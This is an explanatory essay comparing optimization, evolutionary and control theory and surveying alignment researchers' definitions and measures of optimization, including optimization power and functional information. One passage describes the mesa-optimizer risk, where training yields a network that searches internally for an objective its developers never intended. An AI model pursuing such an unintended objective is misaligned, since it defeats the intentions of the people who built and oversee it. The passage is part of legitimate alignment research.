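# Optimization, selection pressure and control: the general theories and their use in reasoning about AI alignment

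## Three fields that study how unlikely outcomes are reached

Optimization theory, evolutionary theory and control theory each study processes that repeatedly produce outcomes that chance alone would hardly ever produce. Optimization theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science, typically studies programs that search a very large set of options for the best one, such as the shortest route through fifty towns. Evolutionary theory explains how plants and animals came to fit their surroundings without a designer. Control theory developed in engineering, around devices such as thermostats that hold a quantity steady despite outside disturbances.

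The three fields share the question of whether one general theory covers them all, so that a result about search algorithms would also hold, suitably translated, for populations and thermostats. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, want such a theory because developers produce these systems by a kind of search, and the finished systems may themselves steer events. They worry, as Dovetail's *Optimization* puts it, that the value of the future depends on the nature of the process that steers it, and that nobody yet understands such processes well in general.

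### Algorithm, population, controller

| | What varies | What scores it | What persists | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search algorithm | The options it tries | An objective function: a rule that gives each option a score | The best option so far, or a record of every try | Whoever chose the objective function |
| Evolving population | The inherited traits of its members | Survival and reproduction | The traits of those that leave the most offspring | Nobody; the surroundings settle which traits do well |
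| Controller | Its actions, and with them the state of the system it steers | The gap between the measured and the desired value | The steered quantity, close to the desired value | Whoever set that value; in a living body, presumably evolution |

A process's search space is the set of all options it could end up with. Search means generating options from that space, scoring them, and using the scores to decide what to try next or what to keep. Lehre (2026), in *Agentic Algorithm Design*, gives a standard formal version, called black-box optimization. An adversary picks an objective function and hides it. The algorithm then repeatedly names an option, and an oracle returns that option's score. The algorithm chooses each new option based on the history of earlier options and their scores. A run is measured by the number of these queries it makes up to the point where it first names a best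 option, and computing between queries isn't counted. This measure is sensible when each score takes a laboratory test or a day of simulation, but poor when scoring is quick and most of the time goes to computing between queries.

*Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) gives one of the simplest algorithms of this kind in four lines. The algorithm starts with a random string of n binary digits and makes a copy in which each digit flips independently with probability 1/n. If the copy scores at least as well as the original, it replaces the original; otherwise the algorithm discards it. The algorithm then copies and compares again, using the string it kept. Computer scientists call this the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm because each round has one parent and one offspring, terms deliberately borrowed from biology.

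In biology, nobody writes down the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* retells one of Darwin's examples, in which wolves with unusually long legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. They leave more young, which inherit the long legs, and the trait spreads over many generations. Even slow breeders such as elephants would multiply without limit if food shortages, disease, predators and weather did not check them. These checks create selection pressure because only some of the animals that could breed do so. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in these respects. Philosophers have since found unusual cases in which populations meet the conditions without evolving or evolve without meeting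 them, but the conditions describe the ordinary case well.

Biologists use "fitness" for the expected number of copies or offspring a variant leaves, usually relative to the population average, and speak of selection pressure where a trait is correlated with fitness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that some authors use "natural selection" only for the step at which variants leave different numbers of offspring, while others use it for the whole cycle of variation, unequal reproduction and inheritance. A comparison with search algorithms needs the whole cycle, because unequal reproduction alone can only favour variants that already exist, just as the (1+1) algorithm would keep its starting string forever if it never flipped a digit.

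Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to the breeding of dogs, pigeons and cattle. A pigeon breeder has a particular kind of bird in mind, but natural selection involves no such intention. Saying that long legs "score well" in wolves is shorthand for saying that wolves with long legs tend to leave more offspring.

Control theory starts with a single system rather than many competing ones. In a draft of their textbook *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) define feedback as an arrangement in which two changing systems influence each other. The system is called closed loop if these influences form a cycle, and open loop if the cycle is broken at any point. A heater on a timer runs open loop because the room's temperature has no effect on it. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature, comparing it with a set point, and turning the heating on or off according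 to the difference. Feedback control in general means choosing each action based on measurements of the system being controlled. Its three stages are sensing, computation and actuation.

Radiators stay hot after the boiler stops, and the sensor lags behind the air, so a thermostat that switched the boiler off only when the room reached the set point would overshoot every time. A good thermostat therefore switches it off a little early. Badly applied feedback can cause more serious problems than overshoot, such as oscillations or a complete loss of control, and sensor errors affect the behaviour of the whole system.

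A controller also doesn't need a computer or a person to run it. On James Watt's steam engines, a pair of spinning balls moved apart as the engine sped up, and a linkage from the balls closed the throttle. The human pancreas also works to a set point, although no one chose it as they would on a thermostat's dial. It releases insulin when blood glucose rises and glucagon when it falls, which keeps the concentration near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres, as Åström and Murray report.

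Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) also emphasizes that a search algorithm can try a thousand options, find 999 of them bad, and lose only time. A heat-seeking missile flies once, so it has no second path to compare with the first, and every correction changes which corrections it can still make. Demski admits that the line between the two types is hard to draw exactly. The types can also be nested. Engineers often find a controller for a robot by searching through many candidates in simulation, and evolution, a selection process, produced the pancreas, which works by control.

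### Twenty binary digits

A toy problem can illustrate all three set-ups. It scores every string of 20 binary digits by the number of ones it contains. This scoring rule is called OneMax, and *When Switching Algorithms Helps* (2026) describes it as a classic theoretical benchmark. *Benchmarking Discrete Optimization Heuristics with IOHprofiler* (2019) notes that researchers in evolutionary computation call it the field's "drosophila", after the fruit fly used in genetics laboratories.

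There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 such strings, and few of them have high scores. One string scores 20, twenty strings score 19, and 190 score 18, while 184,756 score exactly 10. If each digit is set by tossing a fair coin, the mean score is 10 and the standard deviation is √(20 × ¼), or about 2.24. Nearly three in four strings score between 8 and 12.

The (1+1) algorithm receives only scores, so OneMax is harder for it than for a reader, who can see that the answer is a row of ones. In a variant of OneMax, the answer is an arbitrary hidden string, and each guess is scored by the number of digits that match it. This variant is exactly as hard for the algorithm as the original, because the algorithm treats zeros and ones alike.

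A biologist can treat the 20 digits as 20 genes, each with two versions, where every 1 slightly increases the number of offspring. A control engineer can treat them as 20 switches that vibration keeps flipping, while a device reads the switches and turns some of them back on.

### Bits, entropy and the distance between distributions

Comparing such different processes requires a common scale for how unlikely an outcome is. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948 as a mathematics of communication, measures this in bits. An event of probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits, so a 1-in-8 event, such as three heads in a row from a fair coin, is 3 bits. Each further bit halves the probability, and the bits of independent events add up. In the essay *Optimization* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky applied this scale to optimizers and called the measure optimization power. Twenty bits corresponds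 to hitting a target with a probability of about one in a million.

Entropy is the average surprise of the possible outcomes, measured in bits and weighted by probability. It measures how uncertain the result is beforehand. A fair binary digit has an entropy of 1 bit. If the digit is loaded so that it comes up 1 three times in four, a 1 carries 0.415 bits of surprise and a 0 carries 2. The entropy is then 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2, or about 0.81 bits, which is 0.19 lower because the loaded digit is more predictable.

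KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For each outcome one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the distribution P and its probability under the distribution Q, and then averages these logarithms using the probabilities in P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)]

With P as the loaded digit and Q as the fair one, this comes to 0.75 × log₂ 1.5 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.5, or 0.19 bits. The order matters, since the divergence of the fair digit from the loaded one is 0.21 bits. In the study of optimization, Q is usually the baseline, the distribution of outcomes without the optimizer, and P is the distribution with it. If a process rules out all but the best eighth of the baseline and leaves the relative probabilities within that eighth unchanged, every surviving outcome becomes eight times as probable,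 and the divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. Many authors use natural logarithms instead and give the result in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Mutual information is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another. It matters most for control, which depends on measurement. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a sensor reports its position correctly three times in four. Before the reading, the uncertainty about the switch is 1 bit. After the reading, one position has a probability of three quarters, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information between sensor and switch is 0.19 bits. It would be 1 bit for a perfect sensor and 0 for one that reported at random. The 0.19 bits equals the KL divergence of the loaded digit from the fair one, because mutual information is the average KL divergence of the probabilities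 after a reading from the probabilities before it.

### The search for a common theory

Shannon's success prompted one of the earliest direct calls for a general theory of selection. The population geneticist George Price wrote *The Nature of Selection* in about 1971, but it was not published until twenty years after his death (Price, 1995). Price pointed out that Shannon could build on a definition of information that the engineer Ralph Hartley had given in 1928. Hartley had ignored what messages mean and considered only properties that matter to the design of a communication system. Price wanted a definition of selection that was "physical" in the same way and left out all preferring and deciding.

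Price defined selection broadly. Given a set of things, each present in some amount and each having some property, selection is any process that produces a corresponding set in which the amounts depend non-randomly on the property. A shopper who takes seven apples out of twelve is selecting, because the amount of each of the other five becomes zero. Selection also occurs when some hens leave more chicks than others in a breeding season, and when impure crystals in a solution dissolve while pure ones grow. A random draw does not qualify. Price remarked that any housewife who bought "Selected Eggs" would agree if she learned that the seller had picked them at random.

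Search algorithms and evolving populations both fit this definition. A thermostat fits it poorly, if at all, because it controls a single room and does not select warm rooms from a set. One could compare the room's actual state with states it might have been in, but one would then have to decide which possibilities to include and how likely each was.

More than fifty years later, there are several candidates for the theory, but none is settled. Andy Gardner argues in *Price's equation made clear* (2020) that Price's own equation, which divides the change in a population into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission, already provides a general theory of selection. Steven Frank goes further in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) and derives from the equation a single form of update that includes natural selection, the revision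 of beliefs by Bayes's rule and the usual methods for training neural networks as special cases. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2025) extends the equation to heat flow, but presents the result only as a promising candidate for a foundation. Dovetail reports that alignment researchers do not agree on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively. The equation's breadth is also not clearly an advantage, because it may apply to both heredity and heat flow only by assuming little about either, in which case it will predict little about them.

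## What makes a process an optimizer

A natural first definition of optimization is both too broad and too narrow. Under it, a system optimizes a quantity if the quantity is higher than it would be with the system missing or its parts scrambled. The alignment researcher Daniel Filan raised two counterexamples, a bottle cap and a liver. Water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one, but the cap is just a rigid object of a suitable shape. People can't earn money without a liver, but it would be odd to say that a liver optimizes its owner's bank balance. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan added that the definition also leaves out some real optimizers. In a simple case, a room has a backup thermostat that would keep it just as warm if the main one were missing. The main thermostat then fails the test, even though it alone controls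 the temperature.

Since 2019, alignment researchers have proposed several more careful definitions. These differ on whether ordinary things such as thermostats and plants are optimizers, and most don't work well for a program that solves for the best option in a single step.

### Returning to a target

In 2020, Alex Flint proposed defining an optimizing system by how the whole physical system changes over time. Such a system tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system has to include everything involved, so for a house under construction it includes the builders and their food as well as the bricks. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the system still moves toward a finished house because the builders rebuild the wall.

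A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a push. It qualifies only weakly, since a fence would stop it. A robot that lifted the ball over fences would make the system more robust, meaning it could recover from more kinds of disturbance and larger ones. A tree is very robust and may grow a new trunk after someone cuts it down at the base. A heated room with a thermostat also qualifies, as does a guided missile together with its target, at least while the missile has fuel. A capped bottle doesn't, because water already outside it has no tendency to go back in.

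Flint's definition doesn't require dividing a system into a part that optimizes and a part that it acts on. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the optimizer to asking whether the fuel pump is what really moves a car. Some systems do divide neatly, and these are often easy to retarget. Turning a thermostat's dial sets a new target temperature, for example, whereas no tiny change will make a ball settle halfway up a slope.

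*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines robustness formally, using a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. A pattern of live cells is robust for some property, within a set of surroundings, if the grid eventually has that property no matter which of those surroundings the pattern starts in. One pattern, the "eater", destroys small travelling patterns that run into it and ends up alone on the grid, much as the ball ends up at the bottom of the valley. The essay has dropped another example of an optimizing system, the empty grid, which originally counted because stray cells placed on it die out. Stray cells also die out in the empty space around any finite pattern, so every finite pattern would have qualified.

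Critics of Flint's definition point out that mathematicians already call such a target set an attractor, and that attractors are very common. A metal bar that is hot at one end settles to an even temperature, and a black hole draws in the matter around it. Flint accepts that such systems qualify and treats optimization as a matter of degree. The research group Dovetail also accepts this in *Defining optimization*, but finds agents the more interesting class of optimizers. The definition explains little about agents. An agent can typically learn, so it can succeed in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas the ball depends on one particular valley. Flint agrees that the definition doesn't yet capture agency.

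The definition also gives no rule for measuring the sizes of the basin and the target. Consider a program that repeatedly sets a variable to zero. It reduces 256 possible values to one if the variable has 8 bits, and about 18 billion billion to one if it has 64 bits, although the second task is hardly more difficult. The Game of Life essay lists several measures of size, such as the number of live cells or the length of the shortest program that describes a set of patterns, but doesn't choose one. Some goals also have no target set. A driver who wants to go as fast as possible, for example, always prefers a higher speed to the present one. Defining optimization by a score that tends to rise would handle this case better, but Flint worries that one could then find such a score for any system.

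A third objection is that many optimization problems don't involve time, and some methods solve them in one pass. The function x² − 6x + 10, for example, is lowest at x = 3. Gradient descent, a method that repeatedly moves a guess downhill, can halve the distance to 3 at every step. Starting from 11, it goes to 7, 5, 4 and 3.5. If someone overwrites the guess with 100, ten more steps bring it back to within 0.1 of the answer. An algebraic program instead sets the slope, 2x − 6, to zero and divides 6 by 2. If a fault changes the 6 to a 7 just before the division, the program returns 3.5 and never recovers.

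Flint concedes that the definition departs from ordinary usage, in which the algebraic method counts as optimization. Any program that prints a fixed answer, even a wrong one, leaves the same value in its output register whatever number was there at the start, so the fact that the algebraic program always ends with 3 there is not enough to make it an optimizer. Flint defends the definition on the grounds that recovery from disturbance is the more interesting phenomenon. That is a fair reason to study recovery, but the definition is still a poor account of what "optimization" means.

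### Many tries or a single path

Flint's definition puts gradient descent and thermostats in the same class. Demski's distinction in *Selection vs Control* separates them, because gradient descent can try many options and keep one, while a thermostat gets only one path. Natural selection is also a selection process, while plants and missiles are controllers. Demski describes plants as very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated goals with no apparent target stored inside them. A bottle cap is barely a controller, because it has no meaningful sensors or actuators. Demski tries three ways to make the distinction exact and finds each insufficient.

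The quality of feedback separates selection from control only at the extremes. If a program can score options instantly and perfectly, it can check them all, as in selection. If scoring is infeasible, the program has to commit to one option, like a controller that learns how well it has done only when it is too late to choose again. But a neural network's training algorithm usually scores each change on a small sample of the data, so its feedback is noisy, and Demski still regards it as selection. A thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller.

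Another possible criterion for selection is that trying one option doesn't change how good the others are. Demski's counterexample is a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Playing one machine doesn't change the others. But the gambler wins or loses real money on every play, and must weigh trying unfamiliar machines against staying with the best one so far, so Demski counts this as control.

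This suggests a distinction between offline processes, in which only the final result matters, and online ones, in which every intermediate result matters too. Demski likes this criterion best, since it explains why an engineer will let a network perform badly for millions of training steps but won't run the same training on a live website. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it is clearly a case of selection, yet it never reaches a final result and every generation has to survive.

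Demski suspects that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. A chess program needs both analyses. It selects when it compares possible moves, but it acts as a controller in the game itself, where it gets one move per turn and can't take it back. The algebraic program doesn't fit either category neatly. It uses what it knows about the function to commit to a single answer, which makes it more like a controller by Demski's reasoning about resource-intensive scoring, but it doesn't steer anything.

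### Searching the world or searching a model

In 2021, John Wentworth argued that the more important question is where the options exist. A heat-seeking missile and water running downhill both search in the territory, meaning the world itself, while a route planner searches in a map, meaning a model of the world. In Wentworth's example, someone wants the rock in a pile that comes closest to a reference weight without exceeding it. They can use a balance to compare each rock with the reference weight, discard it if it is heavier, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far. Or they can weigh every rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and run the same algorithm on the numbers. Because both methods use the same algorithm, it can't be what separates the two kinds of search.

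For 100 rocks, the search with the balance takes at most 199 comparisons. The spreadsheet needs a scale that gives actual masses, and the scale may drift, or someone may mistype a number or pick up the wrong rock at the end. But someone with the spreadsheet can answer later questions without further weighing, such as which rocks together weigh a kilogram. Whoever makes it has to guess which properties will matter, because a list of masses won't help anyone find the prettiest rock.

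Wentworth's distinction resolves part of Demski's difficulty. The paths that a missile didn't take exist only in somebody's model of the missile, so any list of its options depends on that model. The distinction also moves natural selection into the same category as the thermostat, because natural selection tests real organisms. Critics reply that a map is a physical object too. The spreadsheet is a pattern of charges in a computer, and even a thermostat's two states, "too cold" and "warm enough", might be called a very crude map. Wentworth leaves open how to recognize a map, or a search through one, inside a physical system. This matters for trained neural networks because their makers do not label the parts.

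### Search inside the system

A system can also have a model without searching it. Demski suggests that a guided missile may use a simple model to track its target and then steer by fixed formulas. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Such a missile would not count as an optimizer, because the definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, whatever its behaviour achieves.

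A chess program that looks ahead passes this test. The bottle cap fails. Hubinger and colleagues say it is optimized for holding water, but the optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for it. Plants also fail, because they follow rules that evolution selected in advance. A thermostat fails because it only stores a target temperature and doesn't compare options. The algebraic program has an explicit objective function and finds its best point, but on a literal reading it fails too, because it never searches.

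Hubinger and colleagues treat natural selection as an optimizer whose objective is roughly the spread of an organism's genes, including through its relatives. Their definition requires an optimizer to store its objective and refer to it, but nothing in nature does this for natural selection. They present the comparison only as an analogy and don't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

The definition is narrow because it was written with a particular risk in mind. Training is a search, and it might produce a network that runs its own search with its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. They fear that it would pursue a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that internal search is enough to make an objective coherent. In a footnote they call this assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a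 coherent objective. Demski objects that the definition excludes powerful controllers, which could also do serious harm without planning.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

One might hope to avoid looking inside a system by asking whether its behaviour maximizes some function. The trouble is that every behaviour does. Let π be the rule by which a system picks an action after any history h of past events. Now define a utility function, a score for what happens, as follows:

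U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

The system earns one point at every step, the maximum possible, so it maximizes U. A robot that only twitches maximizes a function that rewards twitching. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a brick has an objective in this sense, and that a bottle cap's objective is to behave like a bottle cap. Kalman's inverse problem in control theory is a more informative version of the question, restricted to finding which costs within a given family make a particular controller optimal.

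Rohin Shah used this construction against a common argument that a very capable AI system would have to make consistent choices, and would therefore maximize a utility function and relentlessly pursue some goal. Shah replied that any behaviour maximizes some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning but argues that it misses an important connection between consistent choice and goals.

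In the usual illustration of inconsistent preferences, someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and a third to get the apple back, ending up with the same apple and three pence less. These trades make no sense under any utility function that depends only on the final fruit and money and increases with money, but they can make sense under one that also assigns value to the act of trading. The requirement of consistency therefore rules out behavior only when something other than the requirement itself limits what the utility function may depend on.

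*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) imposes such a limit. Its utility function depends on a chosen feature of the world, such as whether a mouse gets its cheese, and not on the mouse's own movements. The paper measures how much better an observer can predict the mouse by assuming that it pursues the cheese, with whatever degree of skill fits best, than by assuming that it moves at random. A mouse that always picks the correct one of two directions scores 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. One that picks correctly four times in five scores 0.19 nats, and one that moves at random scores 0. Success at an easier task gives a lower score, because it is weaker evidence that the system was trying. If the utility function could depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic system could score the maximum, which is the triviality that the limit prevents.

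*Agents and Devices* (2018) relies on simplicity instead. A goal is a good explanation of behaviour if it describes the behaviour more briefly than a mechanical account would. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. For a thermostat, "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The paper also considers a neural network from the go program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short. If the network does no internal search, Hubinger and colleagues' definition excludes it, although an opponent would be wise to treat it as trying to win.

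Another criterion is whether a system would adapt its behaviour if it were suitably informed that its actions had different consequences. *Discovering Agents* (2022) defines an agent this way. An existing thermostat isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if its heater began to work differently. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Likewise, the paper generally doesn't count a trained network with fixed weights as an agent by itself, but it does count the training process as one.

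Each of these answers depends on choices somebody has to make. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that whether a thermostat has agency depends on where one draws its boundary and what one takes its goal to be. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They note that the same run through a maze may fit a mouse that wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

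Their examples rule out a single score that a system has however we describe it, but they don't make every description equally good. Two swaps would distinguish the three accounts of the mouse. If someone replaces the cheese with a different piece, a mouse that wanted only the original should ignore it. If the replacement is bread, only a mouse that just wanted to stop being hungry should go for it.

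### What each definition is good for

| | Flint: returns to a target? | Demski: selection or control? | Wentworth: where does it search? | Hubinger and colleagues: internal search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | Neither | World | No |
| Bottle cap | No | Neither | Nowhere | No |
| Thermostat and room | Yes | Control | World | No |
| Plant | Yes | Control | World | No |
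| Guided missile | Yes | Control | World | No, if it steers by formula |
| Chess program | Yes, against opponents it can beat | Both | Model | Yes |
| Natural selection | Depends on the target chosen | Selection | World | Only by analogy |
| Algebraic program | No | Closer to control | Model, without trying options | No |

Some of these verdicts apply a definition to cases that its author didn't discuss. The plant and the algebraic program show that a system can pursue a target robustly without computing the best option, and vice versa. The plant has no explicit objective but reaches its target despite many kinds of damage. The algebraic program has an explicit objective and finds the exact optimum, but a single fault ruins its answer.

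Flint's definition is useful for predicting what will happen if someone interferes with a system, because it requires no knowledge of how the system works inside. Demski's distinction helps an engineer decide how to judge an algorithm, since a bad trial may have almost no consequences in selection but serious ones in control. Wentworth's distinction helps identify the likely source of a failure. A search in a model can go wrong because the model is wrong, while a search in the world uses real time and materials for every trial.

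Hubinger and colleagues' definition is the most useful for predicting what a trained system will do in unfamiliar conditions. A network that only follows learned rules may break down there, while one that searches could keep competently pursuing an objective its developers never intended. But to apply the definition, researchers must be able to find a search inside a network, and AlphaGo's move-picking network shows how hard it would be to detect one from behaviour alone.

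## Measuring optimization in bits

Sorting systems into optimizers and everything else leaves open how much each optimizer achieved. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power addresses this. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) defines it using an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a baseline distribution of outcomes without the optimizer. The optimization power of an outcome x is

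OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

where P is the probability under the baseline. If eight outcomes are equally likely, the second best has an optimization power of −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits.

Of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 binary digits, 21,700 contain 15 or more ones. If the baseline is a fair coin toss for each digit, the probability of getting at least 15 ones is about 1 in 48, so a process that ends with 15 ones counts as 5.6 bits of optimization. A string of 20 ones counts as 20 bits. Each additional one adds more bits than the one before, because strings that score at least as high become rarer at an increasing rate. Going from 10 ones to 11 adds only half a bit, while going from 19 to 20 adds 4.4.

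The number measures how surprising such a good result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was at work. Yudkowsky therefore treats a high number as strong evidence for an optimizer. One reader of the essay objected that this evidence also depends on what an optimizer would have done. If any optimizer present would have achieved at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against there being one, even though chance does that well only once in 1,024 tries. The objection is correct, but it affects only what one can infer from the number, not how the number is defined.

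The preference ordering also has to come from somewhere other than the outcome. Otherwise, any sequence of 30 coin tosses would count as 30 bits of optimization, because we could suppose that someone wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's answer is a version of the simplicity test in *Agents and Devices*. Specifying an arbitrary sequence of 30 tosses takes 30 bits, so saying that someone wanted it doesn't shorten the description, whereas "as many heads as possible" is a short description that would explain a long run of heads.

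### The same formula in biology

Biologists arrived at the same formula independently. As *Metabolism, information, and viability in a simulated physically-plausible protocell* (2024) recounts, Jack Szostak introduced "functional information" in 2003 for biological molecules such as RNA, and Robert Hazen and colleagues extended it in 2007 into a general measure of complexity. Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, give the definition as

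I(E) = −log₂ F(E)

where F(E) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform some function at least to degree E. The function might be speeding up a particular chemical reaction, with E as the increase in speed. This is Yudkowsky's measure with every configuration equally likely in the baseline. RNA has four letters, so there are 4¹⁰ possible strands of ten letters, which is again 1,048,576. If 21,700 of them bound a certain molecule at least as well as the strand in a test tube, that strand would have 5.6 bits of functional information.

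Functional information depends on both the strand and the function. An enzyme that is excellent at one reaction may have no functional information for most others. It is also hard to calculate, because it requires knowing how well every possible configuration works. The protocell study simulated a very simple artificial cell that needs a short molecular strand to run its metabolism. There were far too many possible strands to test, so the study used only the 160 it had simulated. It found that a viable cell needed 1.34 bits, meaning about two in five of those strands would work. The figure for all possible strands could be very different.

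A common shortcut is to count the places in a genome where a change would usually reduce fitness and assign 2 bits to each, since DNA has four letters. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, apply this to humans and get at least 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books. They also show that the method can fail badly, using an example genome of 5 million letters in which each letter's effect on fitness depends on all the others. A population starts with a random genome and adopts helpful mutations one at a time until no single change helps, which takes only about 17 mutations on average. Changing any letter would then usually reduce fitness, so the shortcut gives 10 million bits, although selection left almost all of the letters unchanged.

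Yudkowsky's formula gives a far more sensible answer in this case: about 24 bits. The final genome is fitter than all 15 million of its single-letter neighbours, and their fitness values are essentially unrelated, so it is roughly a one-in-15-million genome.

Peck and Waxman propose their own measure, reproductive information. It is how much uncertainty about an organism's characteristics falls when someone who already knows how fit each possible type would be also takes the theory of natural selection into account. They want to capture the way a cactus suggests a dry environment and a dry environment makes cactuses more likely. The measure is approximately symmetric in this way, like mutual information. Its baseline is a prediction made without the theory of selection, so no one has to imagine a world in which selection doesn't operate.

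### A proposed law

Wong and colleagues propose as a law of nature that a system's functional information will increase if many configurations of the system undergo selection for one or more functions. They intend the law to cover stars and minerals as well as life. For example, about 20 minerals condensed around the earliest ageing stars, while Earth now has more than 5,900 known kinds. Minerals don't reproduce, so selection here means that stable arrangements outlast unstable ones. Like the second law of thermodynamics, the proposed law gives time a direction.

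Part of the law is true by definition. The (1+1) algorithm never accepts a lower score, so its functional information can't fall. More generally, F(E) can't increase as E rises, so any process that keeps better and better performers will gain bits. The law is a substantial claim only if natural systems keep undergoing this kind of selection, and if somebody can specify the function in advance and estimate F(E). Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation isn't currently feasible for most complex evolving systems.

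They also allow functional information to rise because more configurations become possible. If the number of possible configurations doubles and none of the new ones performs the function, every working configuration gains one bit of functional information without working any better.

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch, in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), attacks both this law and assembly theory, another proposed index of complexity. He considers the indices "devoid of meaning" and sees no evidence that natural selection consistently favors complexity. He points out that parasites typically evolve simpler genomes, and that the more complicated protein-making machinery of animals, plants and fungi is neither faster nor more accurate than that of bacteria. He attributes such complications to weak selection in small populations, where chance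 has more influence on which variants spread, so harmful ones can accumulate. The biologist Jerry Coyne, who quotes the paper at length in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025) on the website Why Evolution Is True, agrees with most of this. But he disputes Lynch's claim that complexity has grown in only a few lineages, arguing that most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors.

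Parasites are a good counterexample to a law of increasing complexity, but Wong and colleagues' law concerns functional information. A tapeworm has lost its digestive system, but it may be better than its ancestors at living inside a host, and few possible bodies may be as good at it, so its functional information may have increased. This defence depends on choosing the function after looking at the animal. Lynch's complaint that the law lacks useful definitions of function and information, or any method or data, is therefore more serious than the objection about parasites.

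The dispute predates Lynch's paper. Root-Bernstein (2024) objected to the law in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, and Wong, Bartlett and colleagues answered in *Reply to Root-Bernstein* that increasing complexity is compatible with a world full of simple things. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems* (2026) adopts the law but describes functional information as a system's ability to maintain its integrity and carry out functions, which isn't what −log₂ F(E) measures. Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) defend a more modest version in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*. They use "selection for function" to describe how some tumours, microbial communities and other systems outlast others without reproducing as wholes, and they don't present it as a new cause of evolution. Their version drops the information-theoretic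 definitions, so it doesn't need bits.

### Choosing the baseline

Functional information usually treats all configurations as equally likely. This is a choice, and it can determine the result. Suppose the 20 digits are switches, and vibration leaves each of them on three times in four rather than half the time. A device that gets all 20 switches on then deserves much less credit:

| Ones reached | Bits, if each digit is 1 half the time | Bits, if each digit is 1 three times in four |
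|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 0.7 |
| 19 | 15.6 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 8.3 |

For the switches, an engineer could find the right column by turning the device off and watching. Removing an optimizer and nothing else is often much harder. Yudkowsky has described being driven to an airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict a single turn but can predict that they will arrive. Demski notes that the natural baseline here is a friend who turns at random at every junction. But the passenger believes the car will reach the airport whichever way it turns, because the driver will correct for it. To construct the baseline, the passenger has to forget that the driver is competent while remembering everything else about the city and the car. Demski suspects that any general procedure for this would already need a way to detect agents. If so, the measure can be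 used to check a claim that something is an agent, but not to find agents.

A related problem arises in the room with a backup thermostat. If the baseline removes only the main thermostat, the backup takes over, so the main thermostat's measured optimization is close to zero. Removing both gives a more sensible number, but choosing that baseline requires already knowing what the backup is for.

The alignment researcher Alex Altair accepts that the baseline is a choice. Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) describes a rocket that carries samples from a distant planet back to Earth. Under one baseline, the samples are equally likely to end up anywhere in the region of space that contains both planets. Another includes only outcomes that release the same amount of energy as the rocket's fuel. A baseline with more assumptions built in makes the samples' return less surprising,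 so the return counts as fewer bits of optimization.

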